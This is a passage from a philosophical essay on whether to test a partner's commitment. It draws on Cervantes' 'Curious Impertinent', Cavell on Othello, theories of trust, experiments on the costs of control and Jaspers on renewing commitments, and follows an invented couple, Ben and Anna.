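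Anselmo insists. At first Lotario only pretends to court Camila, but Anselmo spies on them, discovers that his friend has not said a word to her, and makes him promise to try in earnest. Anselmo then leaves town for eight days. Lotario, who now has to look at Camila and think about her virtues, falls in love. Camila writes to her husband asking him to come home, but he tells her to stay where she is, and she eventually gives in to Lotario.

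Later in the tale, Camila learns that Anselmo will be hiding in the next room, so she stages a scene for him in which she defends her honour with a dagger and wounds herself slightly. Anselmo watches and concludes that he has the most faithful wife in the world. He is most certain of her while she is deceiving him, as Jaspers might have expected. When the truth comes out, he dies of grief, leaving a note in which he forgives Camila because she was not obliged to perform miracles.

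Anselmo's test does not even answer his question. He wanted to know whether Camila was faithful in the life they had, but he learned what she would do after he had exposed her to temptation at home and ignored her request for help. Testing her made her unfaithfulness more likely, whereas an expert's inspection of a painting leaves it unchanged.

Lotario's argument about the diamond can also be put in figures. Suppose Ben thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that Anna will stay, and is deciding whether to give up his place in the care home. Let what he gains by relying on a partner who stays be 1, and what he loses by relying on one who leaves be 4 (the numbers are invented). Relying on her is then worth 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25 to him. A perfect test would let him rely on her only if she was going to stay, which is worth 0.85. If the test did no harm, it would therefore be worth 0.60. But suppose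 there is a chance *q* that it drives away an Anna who would have stayed, and that losing her this way costs him a further 10. The test is worthwhile only if

$$0.85 \times 11 \times q < 0.60$$

so *q* must be below about 6 per cent. If more than one in sixteen resolved partners would leave on discovering such a test, Ben should not use it, even though it never gives a wrong answer. Anselmo had less reason than Ben, because no decision of his depended on the result. His test would have been worth nothing to him even if it had been harmless.

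The philosopher Stanley Cavell offers a different explanation of why such people cannot stop. In the last part of *The Claim of Reason* (1979), he discusses Shakespeare's Othello, who demands "ocular proof" that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful and kills her over a handkerchief. On Cavell's reading, Othello has enough evidence and at some level knows that she is faithful, but he cannot bear that she is a separate person of flesh and blood whom he needs and does not control. He turns this difficulty into a question about what she has done, because a question of fact at least seems to have an answer.

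If Ben asks every night whether Anna still means it, and each answer comforts him for an hour, Cavell's account probably applies to him. His trouble is that he depends on someone who is free to leave, and no answer could change that. But it would be unfair to treat every doubt this way. Othello also has a skilful liar at his side, and a man about to give up a place he can never get back has an ordinary reason to want to know. Ben might ask himself what he would do differently if the answer were no, and if he can say, he is probably looking for information.

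### Taking someone's word

Anna may object to a test even if it does her no harm. Richard Moran explains why in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005). When Anna tells Ben that she will stay, she takes responsibility for the truth of what she says and offers that as his reason to believe it. This gives him more than evidence, which is all he gets from a thermometer reading. If Ben treats her words only as evidence of what she is likely to do, he may reach the right belief, but he has rejected the reason she offered, which is why it can be insulting not to be believed.

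In "The Reasons of Trust" (2008), Pamela Hieronymi argues that we can trust someone only for reasons that concern whether they are trustworthy in the matter at hand. Ben may have other excellent reasons to want to trust his wife, Anna. He would be happier, their marriage may depend on it, and she may behave better if he does. On her view, he could not actually trust Anna for those reasons, and the more he has to remind himself of them, the less he trusts her. If he forces himself not to check, he is therefore relying on Anna without fully trusting her.

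Berislav Marušić's view of promising against the evidence depends heavily on what is up to the promiser. He extends this view to the person who receives the promise, drawing on P. F. Strawson's distinction between treating someone as a participant in a relationship and treating her as an object to manage or predict. If Ben works out how many carers leave in the third year and applies the figure to Anna, he treats her staying as something that will happen to her. If he trusts her, he treats staying as her decision and takes her word for what she has decided.

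These arguments show that trusting and forecasting are different activities, but not that Ben must choose permanently between them. He takes Anna's word partly because it has been reliable for years, and Hieronymi's account allows for that kind of reason. A general belief that looking for evidence is rude would also help confidence tricksters. The objection applies best to a particular kind of dishonesty, in which Ben tells Anna that he believes her and then sets a trap for her. He lets her think he has accepted her assurance when he has treated it as one more piece of evidence.

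### The cost of control

Economists have measured how people respond when someone declines to trust them. In "The Hidden Costs of Control" (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld describe an experiment in which one participant, the agent, had 120 points and another, the principal, had none. The agent decided how many points to give up, and the principal received twice that number. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice to him or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. A selfish agent would give nothing if he was free and exactly the minimum if he was not, so a principal who expected selfishness should always have imposed the minimum.

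| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given up when free | Average given up when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

A low minimum therefore backfired, and only the highest one gained the principal enough to offset the loss it caused. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who did said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. About a quarter of the principals imposed the minimum of 5, and nearly half imposed the minimum of 20.

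Later experiments support part of this. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They again found that control made some people give less, but the loss was usually too small to outweigh what the principal gained by forcing the least generous agents to give something. Whether control does more harm than good therefore depends on the group and on the size of the minimum.

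Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic (2011) found that people resent control less when it seems legitimate, for example because it is not aimed at them alone. Anna will probably sign a weekly sheet without a thought if the hospital asks every carer to sign one, but if Ben draws up a sheet just for her, she may start doing only what is on it.

A minimum also restricts what someone can do, whereas a test only observes what she does. An experiment by David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval (2008) is closer to Ben's case because it concerned monitoring. Most participants worked harder when a principal monitored them more closely, but there was some evidence that effort fell once monitoring passed a certain level. Personal links between the principal and the worker contributed to this fall. This is a modest reason to think that checking is riskier between partners than between strangers, though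 no laboratory link resembles a marriage. People in all these experiments also knew about the control, so the results are of little help in judging a test that Anna never discovers, though they suggest that she is likely to mind if she does discover it.

### Secret tests, open questions and shared trials

Most of the case against testing applies only to secret tests. Suppose Ben gets a friend to offer Anna a well-paid job in another city. If she refuses, he has learned something, but he can never tell her how. If she hesitates, he may mistake tiredness for disloyalty. Either way, like Anselmo, he has added to the temptations she already faces.

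Secret checks have one advantage as evidence, because people behave better when they know someone is watching. But Ben can get much the same advantage without a trap by noticing Anna's unguarded habits. He may hear her get up at night to check his breathing, and it would be strange to call that spying. Checking in secret may still be reasonable when there is a real danger. If Ben had reason to believe that Anna was emptying their daughter's savings account, he could look at the statements before saying anything. He would no longer be treating her as a partner in a conversation, but that might be justified.

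An open question deceives nobody, but how much Ben learns from it depends on how he asks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he is 80 per cent confident that Anna is resolved, and that a resolved Anna would always say so. If he has kept the place in the care home and asks calmly, perhaps six in ten wavering partners would admit it. Hearing "I'm staying" should then raise his confidence to about 91 per cent. If he has told her that it would kill him if she left, perhaps only one in ten would admit it, and the same answer should raise his confidence to only about 82 per cent. Ben learns most when Anna can safely give the answer he dreads. Jaspers's ideal of loving struggle also requires that safety, so following it is a good way to collect evidence.

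Couples also face trials that nobody arranges, as Karl Jaspers and his wife did. According to *Karl Jaspers' Conceptions of the Meaning of Life*, he learned at eighteen that he had an incurable disease of the lungs and heart, and read that patients like him died in their thirties at the latest. Gertrud Mayer, who was Jewish, married him in 1910. After 1933, the Nazi government barred him first from university administration, then from teaching and finally from publishing. The regime encouraged men with Jewish wives to divorce them, but Jaspers stayed with her. By the end of the war the couple were in great danger of deportation to an extermination camp, but both survived.

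Such a trial is much better evidence than anything Anselmo devised, because the stakes were real and neither partner was posing for the other. It shows what the two of them could do together, which is not quite the same as how resolved each was alone. If Ben is patient and funny through a terrible winter, he helps to produce the loyalty he observes in Anna. Němec (2024), in *Ascent to the One and Becoming Existence*, describes existential communication as a process in which each self helps to create the other. If that is right, Ben cannot measure a resolve in Anna that is independent of him. But he needs to know how resolved she is when he is there, because that is the resolve he will live with.

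None of this supports arranging a trial. Jaspers says that certainty has to be won anew, but he means Anna's own certainty, which she wins by making up her mind in her present situation. Ben can help her by asking a question she has avoided, but he cannot win that certainty for her by watching how she does in a test. A secret test would also require him to keep his weapons while she gave up hers, which makes it political dealing in Jaspers's sense. His argument therefore supports renewing a commitment more than testing it.

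A line in Jaspers's *Philosophy*, quoted by Shady, seems to suggest the opposite. Jaspers writes that even where I seem to be myself, I am not really present "unless I am doubted". But he means doubt that is open and mutual. Anna can answer it and doubt Ben in return. She might ask whether he wants her to stay because he loves her or because he is afraid of strangers washing him, and he would have to make up his mind too.

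Anna can reaffirm her commitment to stay without reopening the decision. She promised in order to settle the matter, and if she had to decide again every month, she would seem to have promised nothing. But she can't avoid asking whether she still means it, because her resolve, like the gambler's, lasts only as long as she stands by it. When Ben asks, "Do you still mean it?", she can think about what the illness has become, see that she does, and tell him so, without listing reasons to leave. She would have to reconsider only if she found that she no longer meant it.

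Jaspers gives no timetable for this, and a fixed one would probably do harm. He thinks commitments need renewing because situations change, so the time to talk is when something has changed. Anna and Ben might talk when he can no longer manage the stairs, when their daughter leaves home, or when the firm abroad writes again. If Ben asks every Sunday, usually little will have changed since the week before, and Anna may begin to feel accused.

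Anna may also answer, "I don't know any more." In Anselmo's kind of test, that would be a failure, and people who are afraid to fail stage a scene, as Camila did. In Jaspers's kind of conversation, that answer serves the purpose. Anna has not broken her promise, and she and Ben can still find out what has worn her down. They might arrange for a nurse three nights a week and talk again in May. Meanwhile, Ben should keep his place in the care home.
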